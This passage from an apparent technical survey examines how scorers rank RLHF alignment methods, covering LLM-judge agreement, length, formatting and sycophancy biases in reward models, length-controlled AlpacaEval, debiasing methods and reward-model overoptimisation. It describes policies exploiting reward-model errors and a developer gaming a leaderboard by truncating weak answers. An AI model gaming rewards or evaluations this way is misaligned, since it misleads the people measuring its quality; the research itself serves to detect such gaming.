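With data from the 7B model, both evaluators put RLCD far ahead. With data from the 30B model, they rank the methods in opposite orders on two of the three tasks, but those two disagreements are quite different.

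On helpfulness, neither the human raters nor GPT-4 clearly favored one method. The lead in the human ratings is so small that moving one of the 200 ratings by three steps would erase it. The 95% interval for RLCD's share of GPT-4's choices is 44.7% to 50.9%, which includes an even split. Reporting only which method came first would make people and GPT-4 appear to disagree, although both results are consistent with a draw.

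Sampling error can't explain GPT-4's preference for RLAIF's story outlines, which it chose 64% of the time, with a margin of error of 3 points. Human raters leaned towards RLCD, whose score would be a little under two standard errors above a draw if their ratings had a standard deviation of 2 points. GPT-4 was probably using a different standard from the human raters, and testing another thousand prompts wouldn't change that. However, the human score is an average rating and GPT-4's is a win rate, so the two could differ somewhat even if the evaluators agreed on every winner.

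Yang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may disagree with people more often when both responses are good. If so, GPT-4 is least useful for confirming a scorer's ranking when the methods are close in quality.

### Preference Proxy Evaluations: 20 models and 16,038 votes

Comparisons of five methods can't establish how well scorers rank in general. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) benchmark, which tests scorers on many more models. Its human data come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models the same question and vote for the better response. The data include 16,038 votes from 6,120 people on responses by 20 models, with prompts in more than 121 languages.

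The pair-level measure is accuracy, leaving out votes for a tie. The method-level measures treat the scorer as if it had cast the votes, and compare the results with the human ones:

- Kendall's tau compares the two rankings of the 20 models. So does Spearman's correlation, which gives more weight to models that are many places out of order.
- Row-wise Pearson correlation takes each model's win rates against the others and checks whether the scorer's figures rise and fall with the human ones.
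- Separability is the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals don't overlap, so it shows how often the scorer finds a clear difference.
- Confidence agreement rewards the scorer for clear differences in the same order as people's and penalises it for clear differences in the opposite order.
- The Brier score is the average squared error in the scorer's estimated probability that one model ranks above another. Lower is better.

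The table shows eight evaluators. The number of misordered model pairs is calculated from τ and the 190 pairs that 20 models make. The last column gives accuracy on the response pairs in which people voted for the shorter response.

| Evaluator | Pair-level accuracy | Kendall's tau | Model pairs in the wrong order | Accuracy when people chose the shorter response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (LLM judge) | 67.7% | 0.86 | 13 | 52.7% |
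| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.82 | 17 | 55.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (LLM judge) | 65.7% | 0.91 | 9 | 59.9% |
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 3.1 8B | 62.4% | 0.72 | 27 | 54.7% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 62.0% | 0.52 | 46 | 39.8% |
| ArmoRM | 60.6% | 0.77 | 22 | 56.8% |
| NaiveVerbosityModel | 59.8% | 0.29 | 67 | 6.1% |
| Skywork-Reward, Gemma 2 27B | 56.6% | 0.84 | 15 | 54.5% |

The bottom two rows resemble the two imaginary scorers at the start of this section. NaiveVerbosityModel, a baseline that evidently just favours longer responses, has the higher accuracy of the two but misorders 67 pairs of models. The Gemma-based Skywork model has the lowest accuracy of any evaluator in the study, yet it misorders only 15 pairs. Its mistakes must be spread fairly evenly across the 20 models, so they mostly cancel over the roughly 1,600 comparisons that involve each model. Random errors would also explain its fairly low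 separability (69%, compared with 85% for Athene-RM-70B), because they shrink the measured gaps between models.

With fewer prompts, random errors cancel out less. On the 2,564 mathematics prompts, the Gemma-based model's τ falls to 0.60, while Athene-RM-70B's falls only to 0.78. The Gemma-based model's larger fall may be partly due to weakness at mathematics, but a low-accuracy scorer still needs a large test set.

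Eurus and the Llama-based Skywork model have almost the same accuracy, but Eurus misorders 46 pairs of models while Skywork misorders 27. Eurus is also right on only 40% of the response pairs in which people chose the shorter response, which suggests that many of its mistakes favour wordier models.

The judge's prompt also affects the results. With a prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an accuracy of 67.3% and a τ of 0.88. With one from AlpacaEval, its accuracy was only 2 points lower, but its τ fell to 0.72. Naming the judge model therefore doesn't fully describe a check unless the paper also prints the prompt.

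PPE's second dataset tests whether scorers recognise correct answers. It has 2,555 prompts from five benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and following precise instructions, with 32 responses to each prompt from the same model. The researchers measure how accurately a scorer tells a correct response from an incorrect one, and how well its scores separate the two groups overall (the area under the ROC curve). They also draw K responses, keep the one with the highest score and record how often it is correct as K rises from 1 to 32. From this they report the best result at any K, the result at 32 and the distance from a perfect chooser.

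Athene-RM-70B had the highest average accuracy on this dataset, at 69%, just ahead of Claude 3.5 at 68%. The Gemma-based Skywork model scored 56%. On programming tasks, many reward models selected worse responses as K grew, a sign of overoptimisation.

### A good scorer can be a poor training signal

Frick and colleagues also tested which of these measures predicts how well a reward model works in training. They sampled 16 responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for each of 8,000 prompts. They then used each of nine reward models to build a preference dataset, pairing the response the model scored highest with one chosen at random from its ranking. They trained a policy on each dataset with DPO and entered all nine policies in Chatbot Arena, where the policies and three comparison models received 12,190 votes over six days.

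| Reward model that chose the training pairs | Policy's Arena score | Reward model's pair-level accuracy | Reward model's Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 66.6% | 0.82 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 64.6% | 0.78 |
| InternLM2-7B | 1204 | 62.1% | 0.57 |
| OffsetBias (Llama 3 8B) | 1200 | 59.1% | 0.52 |
| ArmoRM | 1189 | 60.6% | 0.77 |
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 3.1 8B | 1176 | 62.4% | 0.72 |
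| Skywork-Reward, Gemma 2 27B | 1173 | 56.6% | 0.84 |
| InternLM2-20B | 1173 | 61.0% | 0.56 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 1172 | 59.3% | 0.68 |

The starting model scored 1178, and four of the nine policies scored slightly lower. The best policy scored 38 points higher, which on the Arena scale means that people would choose its response over the starting model's about 55% of the time. Each score has a 95% interval of about 10 points either way.

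Accuracy on human votes best predicted the Arena scores, with a correlation of 0.71 calculated from the table, while Kendall's tau (0.06) and Spearman's correlation had almost no predictive value. On the correctness data, accuracy and the area under the ROC curve predicted best, and mathematics was the most informative subject. A reward model's scores in its weaker categories predicted more than its average score did, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weakness during training. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results, but the researchers had chosen popular models that did well on it, which leaves little variation to correlate.

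Nine reward models are too few for a firm conclusion. The 95% interval for a correlation of 0.71 runs from about 0.1 to 0.9, and for 0.06 it runs from about −0.6 to 0.7. The result also depends heavily on the two Athene models, which several of the benchmark's researchers helped build. Without them, the correlation for accuracy falls to 0.28. The researchers caution that they tested only DPO on one base model, and that different qualities in a reward model may matter for PPO.

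For choosing an outside scorer to compare methods, τ is more relevant than accuracy, and this experiment does not show otherwise, because training and scoring use a reward model in different ways. To build the training pairs, each reward model selected the highest-scoring of 16 responses from one language model, so its random errors influenced the selection on every prompt. An outside scorer's results are averaged over all the prompts, so its random errors mostly cancel. The Gemma-based Skywork model predicted well which of 20 models people preferred, but the policy trained on its selections did no better than the starting model. InternLM2-7B produced the third-best policy but misordered 41 of the 190 pairs of models.

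A τ of 0.8 or 0.9 on this benchmark still overstates how well a scorer can rank the policies in a typical alignment paper. The benchmark's 20 models range from a 7-billion-parameter Starling to GPT-4o, and many pairs are easy to order. Alignment papers usually compare policies trained from the same base model, which are more like the nine policies in this experiment. The best and worst of those nine are only 44 Arena points apart, and even about 2,000 votes per policy did not clearly separate most neighbours in the ranking.

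## Length, format and style biases that change the ranking

Starting from the same base model, one alignment method may produce a policy that writes long responses full of bullet points, while another may produce one that writes short paragraphs. If the reward model scores responses higher for length or formatting, the increase can outweigh a real difference in quality and change the ranking.

A simple model of a single score shows how:

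score = quality + b × feature + noise

Quality is how good people would judge the response to be. The feature is something countable, such as length in tokens, and b is the amount by which the scorer overrates (or, if negative, underrates) each unit of it. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) splits a reward the same way, into a quality part and a length part that equals a coefficient times the response's length. Over many prompts the noise mostly cancels, which leaves

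measured gap = (quality of A − quality of B) + b × (feature of A − feature of B)

Suppose A's responses are better than B's by 0.3 points on average, but A's are 250 tokens long and B's are 400. The scorer adds 0.3 points for every 100 tokens. The measured gap is then 0.3 + 0.003 × (250 − 400) = −0.15, so B ranks first by 0.15 points.

If both methods wrote 400 tokens, the bias would add 1.2 points to each and A would lead by the full 0.3. A bias of any strength changes the ranking only if it affects the methods unequally, but then even a weak one can decide a close comparison. Researchers should report each method's average for every suspect feature beside its scores. These features are easy to count. For example, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and the double asterisks that mark bold text.

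The choice of alignment method can create a gap in these features. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, trained policies with reward models that favoured bold text and lists. Policies trained with iterative DPO or PPO, which both learn from new responses during training, used more of this formatting than those trained with ordinary DPO. Iterative DPO needed 20,000 pairs to reach the level that ordinary DPO reached with 60,000.

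### Bold text, lists and the order of eight models

To measure format biases, Zhang and colleagues collected responses from seven language models to real users' prompts. They kept the responses that contained a particular pattern, such as bold text, and made a second version of each without the pattern. Each evaluator then chose between the two versions. With 200 pairs per pattern, an evaluator with no bias should choose the formatted version 50% of the time, give or take 7 points. The table shows how often four evaluators chose it.

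| Evaluator | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (LLM judge) | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 27.0% |
| FsfairX (Llama 3 8B) | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias (Llama 3 8B) | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 62.0% |

ArmoRM showed almost no bias for lists but chose the bold version nearly every time. OffsetBias is FsfairX trained further on data meant to remove several other biases. It has a weaker preference for bold text than FsfairX but a stronger one for lists. GPT-4 Turbo favoured all five patterns, so when GPT-4 agrees with a scorer's ranking, both may be responding to formatting.

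These percentages show how consistently an evaluator favours a pattern, not how much the pattern adds to the score. A scorer that gave bold text an extra 0.01 points every time would reach 100% but hardly affect a ranking. To estimate b, researchers can average the score difference between the two versions.

Very little training data is enough to create such a bias. In a reward model trained on filtered data, adding 0.7% list-favouring pairs raised the model's preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. Adding 0.7% bold-favouring pairs raised its preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%.

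The researchers also trained a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for format. Training penalised any correlation between the quality output and the number of bold words or list items. This reduced the preference for bold text from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%. They then ranked eight models on the AlpacaEval prompts with a standard reward model and with the debiased one. The ranks below for the standard reward model are calculated from the reported changes in rank.

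| Model | Rank, standard reward model | Rank, debiased reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1 | 2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained with WPO | 4 | 6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6 | 8 |
| OpenPipe's GPT-4 Turbo system | 7 | 3 |
| GPT-4 (1106 preview) | 8 | 7 |

Nine of the 28 pairs of models change order, so Kendall's tau between the two rankings is only 0.36. In eight of the nine, a Llama model falls below a Claude or GPT-4 model. The paper lists ranks without scores, so some of the models that changed order may have been nearly tied. It also doesn't compare either ranking with human rankings. The debiased model still puts an 8-billion-parameter Llama above GPT-4, which the researchers attribute to a remaining bias from the reward model's own Llama base.

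### Where scorers and people disagree

A model's preference for lists is a bias only if people don't share it, so *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) had both people and models judge the same pairs of responses. The study covered five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness.

For each feature, the researchers had GPT-4o answer 100 questions. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. The study compared the two rewritten versions, so any side effects of rewriting should appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers also tested four reward models, all trained on Skywork's earlier preference data, and three LLM judges.

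The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. The rate was above 50% for vagueness and jargon, about 41% for sycophancy and about 13% for structure. The reward models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time, but people usually preferred it too. Averaged over the five features, the level of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

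LLM judges chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. They are therefore a poor check on a scorer when one method's policy flatters the user more than another's.

The researchers built pairs that differ mainly in one feature, which removes most of the other reasons to prefer either response. The 39.4% therefore doesn't mean that these reward models are right on only 61% of ordinary pairs. Human disagreement also limits how well any scorer could do on the constructed pairs. The result is stronger as a comparison between features. On these questions, a method that made its policy vaguer would gain far more undeserved credit than one that made it use more lists.

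### Biases that persist in leading scorers

Some newer reward models are biased against length rather than towards it. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, comparing an incorrect answer of about 180 words with a correct one of about 170 and a padded correct one of about 480. OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model was no better than chance at choosing the short correct answer over the incorrect one, but it usually chose the padded correct answer. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to prevent a bias towards length, were more likely to choose the incorrect answer when the correct one was padded.

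The sign of b can therefore differ between scorers. In the opening example, a scorer that subtracted 0.3 points per 100 tokens would put A ahead by 0.75, which is the right order but more than twice the real lead. If B were the better method, the same scorer could wrongly put A first. Researchers therefore have to measure a scorer's length bias rather than assume it favors longer responses.

All five scorers also gave higher scores to confident answers. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty, and they scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. A method that trains a policy to express uncertainty could therefore lose points even when the uncertainty is justified.

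The scorers were also sycophantic. When the researchers added a user's wrong answer to questions that a scorer could answer correctly by itself, the scorer favoured agreement with the user in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. Allen AI's scorer, which had one of the higher benchmark scores, did so in 58%.

To measure how sensitive scorers are to particular models' styles, the researchers used 4,800 responses written by 24 language models. For each of ten other language models, they calculated how much more probability that model assigned to a response than the other nine did, and correlated this with each scorer's rewards. The average correlation was only about 0.1 in magnitude, but every scorer had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with individual models. Correlations of that size account for 4% to 16% of the variation in how a scorer ranks responses. Some of this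 variation may reflect quality, because responses that resemble a good model's writing may also be better. But if two policies learned from different models' outputs, the scorer may favour one for its style. Value biases inherited from a scorer's base model can have a similar effect.

### A higher benchmark rank and social bias

Choosing a scorer with a higher benchmark score doesn't reliably reduce social bias. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* tests whether reward models score sentences that follow a stereotype higher or lower than sentences that go against it. Across 24 models, RewardBench score correlated positively with avoiding stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52), but negatively with avoiding those about gender (−0.37). The gender result gives no reason to think that better-ranked models are less biased on gender, but its 95% interval runs from about −0.7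 to just above zero, so it isn't firm evidence that they are more biased.

The study also gives a reason not to average over kinds of bias. The leading reward models tended to avoid racial and religious stereotypes but to favour gender and occupational ones, so the two could cancel and leave a model's overall score close to zero. In the formula, b is negative for one feature and positive for another. These biases cancel in a comparison of methods only if the methods differ equally on both features. A policy trained to avoid gender stereotypes could lose points on every prompt where they matter. The test items are continuations of a sentence or two, so the size of the effect on full chatbot responses is unknown.

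### Regression on length

A researcher who can't find an unbiased scorer can try to correct a biased scorer's results. The best-known correction is for AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses with a baseline model's. AlpacaEval's developers did not control for length at first, because people in their data also tended to prefer longer responses. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, model developers could exploit that preference. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, found that telling the baseline model to give as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own normal responses to 64.3%, while telling it to be concise lowered the win rate to 22.9%.

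Their correction predicts each verdict with a logistic regression:

P(the model's response wins) = σ( model term + φ · tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + prompt term )

The model term represents the quality difference between the two models. The prompt term allows for prompts that are harder for one model than for the other. In the length term, φ is the strength of the length effect, and tanh makes extra length count for less and less, so a difference of one standard deviation contributes 0.76φ and a difference of two contributes 0.96φ. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predictions to estimate the win rate if both models had written at the same length.

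After the correction, the baseline model's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% with the same instructions. One version of GPT-4, whose responses were little more than half as long as the baseline's, gained 20 places as its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07), which is suggestive but not conclusive evidence of an improvement.

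The same idea works with a reward model's scores and ordinary linear regression. For each prompt, subtract B's score from A's, which also removes the prompt's offset, and fit

score difference = a + b × (length of A − length of B) + error

The intercept a estimates A's lead at equal length. In the opening example, the average score difference is −0.15, the slope is 0.003 per token and A's responses are 150 tokens shorter, so a = −0.15 + 0.003 × 150 = 0.30.

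The estimate depends on the data near equal length, so if A's response is shorter on almost every prompt, the regression has to extrapolate. The correction can also hide bad responses. Dubois and colleagues describe a developer who cuts off responses to the prompts on which a model does badly. The regression then attributes the poor results to length and removes the penalty. They limit this by lightly penalising large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor performance to the model term first. A policy that sometimes answers a harmless request with a one-line refusal would benefit in the same way, even if nobody intended to cheat.

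### Matched comparisons

Researchers can avoid the regression by comparing only responses of similar length, for example by keeping only the prompts where the two lengths differ by less than 10%. This requires no assumption about the shape of the length effect, but it discards data. If 150 of 1,000 prompts remain, the confidence interval becomes about 2.6 times as wide. The remaining prompts may also be unusual. When a normally wordy policy gives a short response, the question may have been simple, or the policy may have failed to answer it.

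Formatting is easier to match across methods. A script can strip the bold markers, headings and bullet symbols from every response, and scoring the plain versions with a reward model takes little compute. If method A leads only when the formatting is present, the formatting produced the lead. The reward model may be less reliable on plain text if its training data contained little of it, and flattening a table removes structure that carries meaning. Features such as jargon and vagueness are harder to remove because another language model has to rewrite the responses and may change their content.

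### Debiased scorers and their limits

Another remedy is to change the scorer. A reward model turns each response into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and computes the score from that. Fein and colleagues averaged the hidden states of padded correct answers and of concise ones, and took the difference between the averages as the direction for length. They removed the component along that direction from each response's hidden state before computing the score. On RewardBench 2 responses, this reduced the DeBERTa scorer's correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07. The five scorers' average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

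The method also reduced biases related to uncertainty and to an answer's position in a list. It failed for sycophancy, because a scorer that gave less credit for agreeing with users who were wrong also gave less credit for agreeing with users who were right, or became worse in some other way.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edit only the last step, the set of weights that turns the hidden state into a score. Their method covers seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. It works in three steps:

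1. An auxiliary network learns which patterns in the hidden state go with each attribute. For most attributes, it learns from rewritten responses as well as natural differences.
2. For each attribute, the method chooses how strongly to change the weights, subject to a limit on the loss of accuracy on ordinary preference pairs.
3. Given a new set of responses, it selects the attributes that affect the scores most and applies those edits. It needs no preference labels for this step.

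Applying the edits together to five reward models raised their average accuracy by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points on three benchmarks designed to expose such biases. The largest gain came on 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs in which the response the voter rejected was at least 1.3 times as long as the chosen one and had at least as much formatting. The original reward models scored the voter's choice higher on 32.8% of these pairs, and the edited models did so on 50.8%.

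That gain is hard to interpret. A rule that always picked the shorter response would get 100%, probably more than an ideal scorer would, since voters disagree with one another. An edited scorer could therefore improve on this benchmark by undervaluing length. The limit in step 2 offers some protection, and a training experiment offers some reassurance. Policies trained with an edited reward model wrote shorter responses than policies trained with the original, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated their quality higher for one base model and almost the same for the other.

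A researcher who uses such a scorer should choose the edits once and keep them fixed. The method selects its edits from the responses it scores, so adding another policy to the comparison could change the scorer for every policy. The method also can't correct for an attribute that nobody listed in advance.

Correcting for one feature can hide a shift to another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama policy with a Skywork reward model and subtracted 4 or 8 reward points per 100 tokens to discourage long responses. The responses became shorter but also overconfident, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level. A comparison that controlled only for length would miss this change, and a scorer that favours confidence would reward it.

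Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed test set can't show whether a bias has gone, moved to another feature, or been overcorrected. They surveyed 30 published remedies and found that none was reported with enough evidence to tell which had happened. They recommend examining the responses of policies optimised with the corrected reward model and tracking several features at once. The danger is smaller for an outside scorer, because no policy has optimised its score. But researchers should still check a debiased scorer on responses from the policies being compared, since a correction that works on a benchmark may not work on those responses.

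### How much length and structure people want

People like some of the features that these remedies remove. As the NaiveVerbosityModel baseline showed, voters on Chatbot Arena tend to choose the longer response. In the Skywork data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, annotators chose a structured response over an unstructured one 65.5% of the time. A list of steps is easier to follow than a paragraph, and a longer response may contain a warning that a shorter one left out. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore argue that a scorer should favour each feature as often as people do, which may not be half the time.

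In one study, further training reward models on pairs in which the rejected response had an exaggerated feature reduced their average rate of disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%, with large improvements for vagueness and jargon. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The original reward models had favoured structure about as often as people did, and sycophancy less often, so the extra training made them favour both too rarely.

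Regression on length can lead to the same mistake, because its slope combines the scorer's bias with any real value people place on length. The opening example assumed this value was zero. The table shows A's real lead over B under other assumptions. The scores are the same in every case, with B ahead by 0.15 in the raw averages and A ahead by 0.30 after the correction.

| Real value to people of 100 extra tokens | Real difference in quality |
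|---|---|
| 0 points | A better by 0.30 |
| 0.1 points | A better by 0.15 |
| 0.2 points | No difference |
| 0.3 points | B better by 0.15 |

In the last row, the raw scores ranked the methods correctly and the correction reversed that ranking. Researchers can't tell from the scorer's output which row applies, so they should report the comparison both with and without the correction. If the same method leads in both, the value people place on length doesn't matter much, provided it lies between zero and the full slope. If the leader changes, only human judgements of these methods' responses can show which is better.

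## Errors shared by the scorer and the training signal

Training teaches a policy to exploit errors in its reward model. If the scorer shares some of those errors, the policy can score higher without improving, even though it was never trained against the scorer. Average scores do not distinguish this gain from a real improvement.

### A best-of-16 example

Best-of-n sampling is the easiest case to calculate. Suppose a policy generates 16 responses to a prompt, each with a real quality q. The training reward model scores each response q + e and the scorer scores it q + f, where e and f are their errors. q, e and f are each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Quality is independent of both errors, and the errors have correlation ρ. Best-of-n sampling selects the response with the highest q + e.

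1. The training score q + e has a variance of 2, so its standard deviation is 1.41. The highest of 16 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The selected response therefore has an average training score of 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50.
2. Quality and error contribute equally to the variance, so each accounts for half of the 2.50 on average. Real quality rises by 1.25, and the training reward model's error makes up the other 1.25.
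3. The scorer's error is on average ρ times the training reward model's error, or 1.25ρ.
4. The scorer therefore reports a gain of 1.25 + 1.25ρ = 1.25 × (1 + ρ).

If the scorer's errors are uncorrelated with the training reward model's (ρ = 0), the measured gain is the true gain of 1.25. If ρ is 0.5, the measured gain is 1.87, which overstates the true gain by half. If ρ is 1, the measured gain equals the training reward model's 2.50, so the scorer provides no check on that model.

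This false credit can rank best-of-16 above a better method that uses no reward model, as in the earlier example of the accurate and the unrelated scorer. But a scorer with ρ = 0.5 would still correctly rank best-of-16 above best-of-4, because it overstates both gains by the same factor.

The factor of 1 + ρ assumes that quality and both errors vary equally. If their standard deviations are σ_q, σ_e and σ_f, the factor becomes

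1 + ρ · σ_e · σ_f / σ_q²

When a policy's responses are all about equally good, the training reward model has few real differences in quality to select on. If the standard deviation of real quality (σ_q) is 0.5, the standard deviations of the two models' errors are both 1, and the correlation between those errors (ρ) is 0.5, the gain measured by the scorer is three times the real gain. The calculation also assumes that the 16 responses are independent and that the two models' errors are related in the same way for selected responses as for ordinary ones. The last assumption is the least safe, because optimisation can produce responses unlike any in either model's training data.

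### A reward model as the truth

Measuring overoptimisation precisely takes more human labels than most groups can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as ground truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90% of these to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and measured the results with the gold model.

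They plotted the gold score against the distance d that the policy had moved from its starting point. This is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of the policy's responses have changed. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so 16 responses give a d of about 1.35. With the starting policy's score set to 0, two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

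best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and β determines how strongly it bends downwards. In the best-of-n formula, the score peaks at d = α/(2β). The researchers chose this formula using up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so policies could optimise against them for longer before the gold score fell. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

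The researchers also derive the rule behind step 2. If a proxy's score is real quality plus independent normal noise, the share of any gain in score that comes from quality equals quality's share of the score's variance. Under that rule, more optimisation always improves quality, yet their gold scores eventually fell. They attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy may learn from ordinary responses that longer is better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

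Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to study repeated retraining. In each of four rounds, they collected new gold labels on the latest policy's responses, trained a new proxy and optimised against it. Overoptimisation shrank, especially when they kept the data from earlier rounds, but some remained after the fourth round whatever design they used. In a real project, retraining on new human labels also can't remove a mistake that the labellers keep making.

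Gao and colleagues warn that their synthetic results might not transfer to real settings because there may be "substantial correlation" between their reward models, which all used the GPT-3 architecture. A proxy might therefore match the gold model more closely than a real reward model matches people, and the experiment would then understate overoptimisation.

### Reward models that differ only in their random seeds

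Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much two closely related reward models share. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text each model saw. They then fine-tuned each language model into a reward model five times with different seeds, for a total of 25 reward models per size and task. One task was summarising Reddit posts, and another was responding helpfully to the prompts in Anthropic's dialogue data.

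The 25 models of a given size had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs. On summaries, for example, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models differed much more in which response they scored highest. Two of the largest models gave their highest score to the same summary out of 16 only 40% of the time when they had different pretraining seeds, compared with 57% when they shared one.

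The table, calculated from the paper's results, shows how much best-of-16 sampling raised the average score. The gain is largest when measured by the reward model that selected the responses.

| Task and reward-model size | Gain according to the selecting model | Gain according to models with the same pretraining | Gain according to models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million parameters | 1.10 | 1.04 | 0.89 |
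| Summaries, 770 million | 1.67 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 1.78 | 1.58 | 1.35 |
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 1.42 | 1.31 | 1.11 |
| Helpfulness, 770 million | 1.39 | 1.25 | 1.11 |
| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 1.51 | 1.34 | 1.23 |

Scores from models with the same pretraining show 89% to 95% of the gain, and scores from models with different pretraining show 75% to 81%. In the best-of-16 example, this share is (1 + ρ)/2. If quality and error vary equally in these models, as in the example, their errors correlate at 0.8 to 0.9 with shared pretraining and 0.5 to 0.6 without it. The example's ρ of 0.5 is therefore plausible for two reward models that learned from the same preference data.

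The table alone can't establish that correlation, because differences in real quality would also make the models' scores agree. If quality accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in each model's scores, models with different pretraining could produce these results without sharing any errors. Telling the two explanations apart requires a measure of quality from outside this group of reward models.

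Eisenstein and colleagues also apply their finding to the original overfitting test, in which Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of their data. Both reward models started from language models with the same pretraining data, so the gap between their scores may understate how far the policies had exploited the reward model used in training.

### What a second model catches and what it misses

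Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula can illustrate what happens when a scorer shares only part of the training reward model's error. If real quality is d(1 − 0.4d) and the training reward model's score is d, the error is 0.4d². A scorer that shares half of this error gives a score of d(1 − 0.2d).

| Responses per prompt | Distance d | Real quality | Scorer | Training reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
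| 12 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 1.90 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 0.00 | 1.25 | 2.50 |

Real quality is highest at 12 responses, but the scorer's average keeps rising until 1,400, when the policy is no better than it was at the start. The gap between the scorer's average and the training reward model's widens throughout, which reveals some of the problem, but a researcher who waits for the scorer's average to fall will notice far too late. If one method stops at 12 responses and another continues to 1,400, the scorer ranks the worse method first.

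Eisenstein and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiments include both outcomes. They trained policies with different penalties for drifting from the starting model, then scored the results with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data. For summarisation policies trained against a single reward model of the smallest size, the larger model's average score was −0.97 with the strongest penalty, −0.40 with a moderate one and −1.78 with the weakest. The drop with the weakest penalty reveals overoptimisation, in which the policy exploited errors in its reward model that the larger model did not share.

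For policies trained against the 3-billion-parameter reward models, the larger model's average score on summaries kept rising as the penalty weakened, right up to the weakest setting. The researchers also had PaLM 2, which had not seen the preference data, compare the policies' responses with the starting policy's. This comparison showed more overoptimisation, with win rates falling as the policies moved further from the starting policy. The researchers conclude that an evaluator trained on the same preference data as the training reward model can overestimate performance.

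Some errors were common to every reward model they examined. They looked for ways in which the trained policies' responses differed sharply from the preference data, and then checked policies trained on five reward models with different pretraining seeds, as well as on the average of the five:

- On helpfulness prompts, the share of responses in a list format rose to about 50% for three of the five models and for the average. In the preference data, it was about 8% for chosen and rejected responses alike.
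- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length under the average of the five. The longest passage they shared with the original post also doubled.
- On a third task, summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

Reward models can disagree about ordinary responses and still make the same mistake on unusual ones. If preferred summaries in the training data are slightly longer than rejected ones, every reward model trained on that data may learn to favor length, even at lengths it has never seen. Training then pushes the policy towards those lengths. A second reward model catches errors that come from one model's random seed or small size, but it misses errors that both models learned from the data.

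### Changing the metric in machine translation

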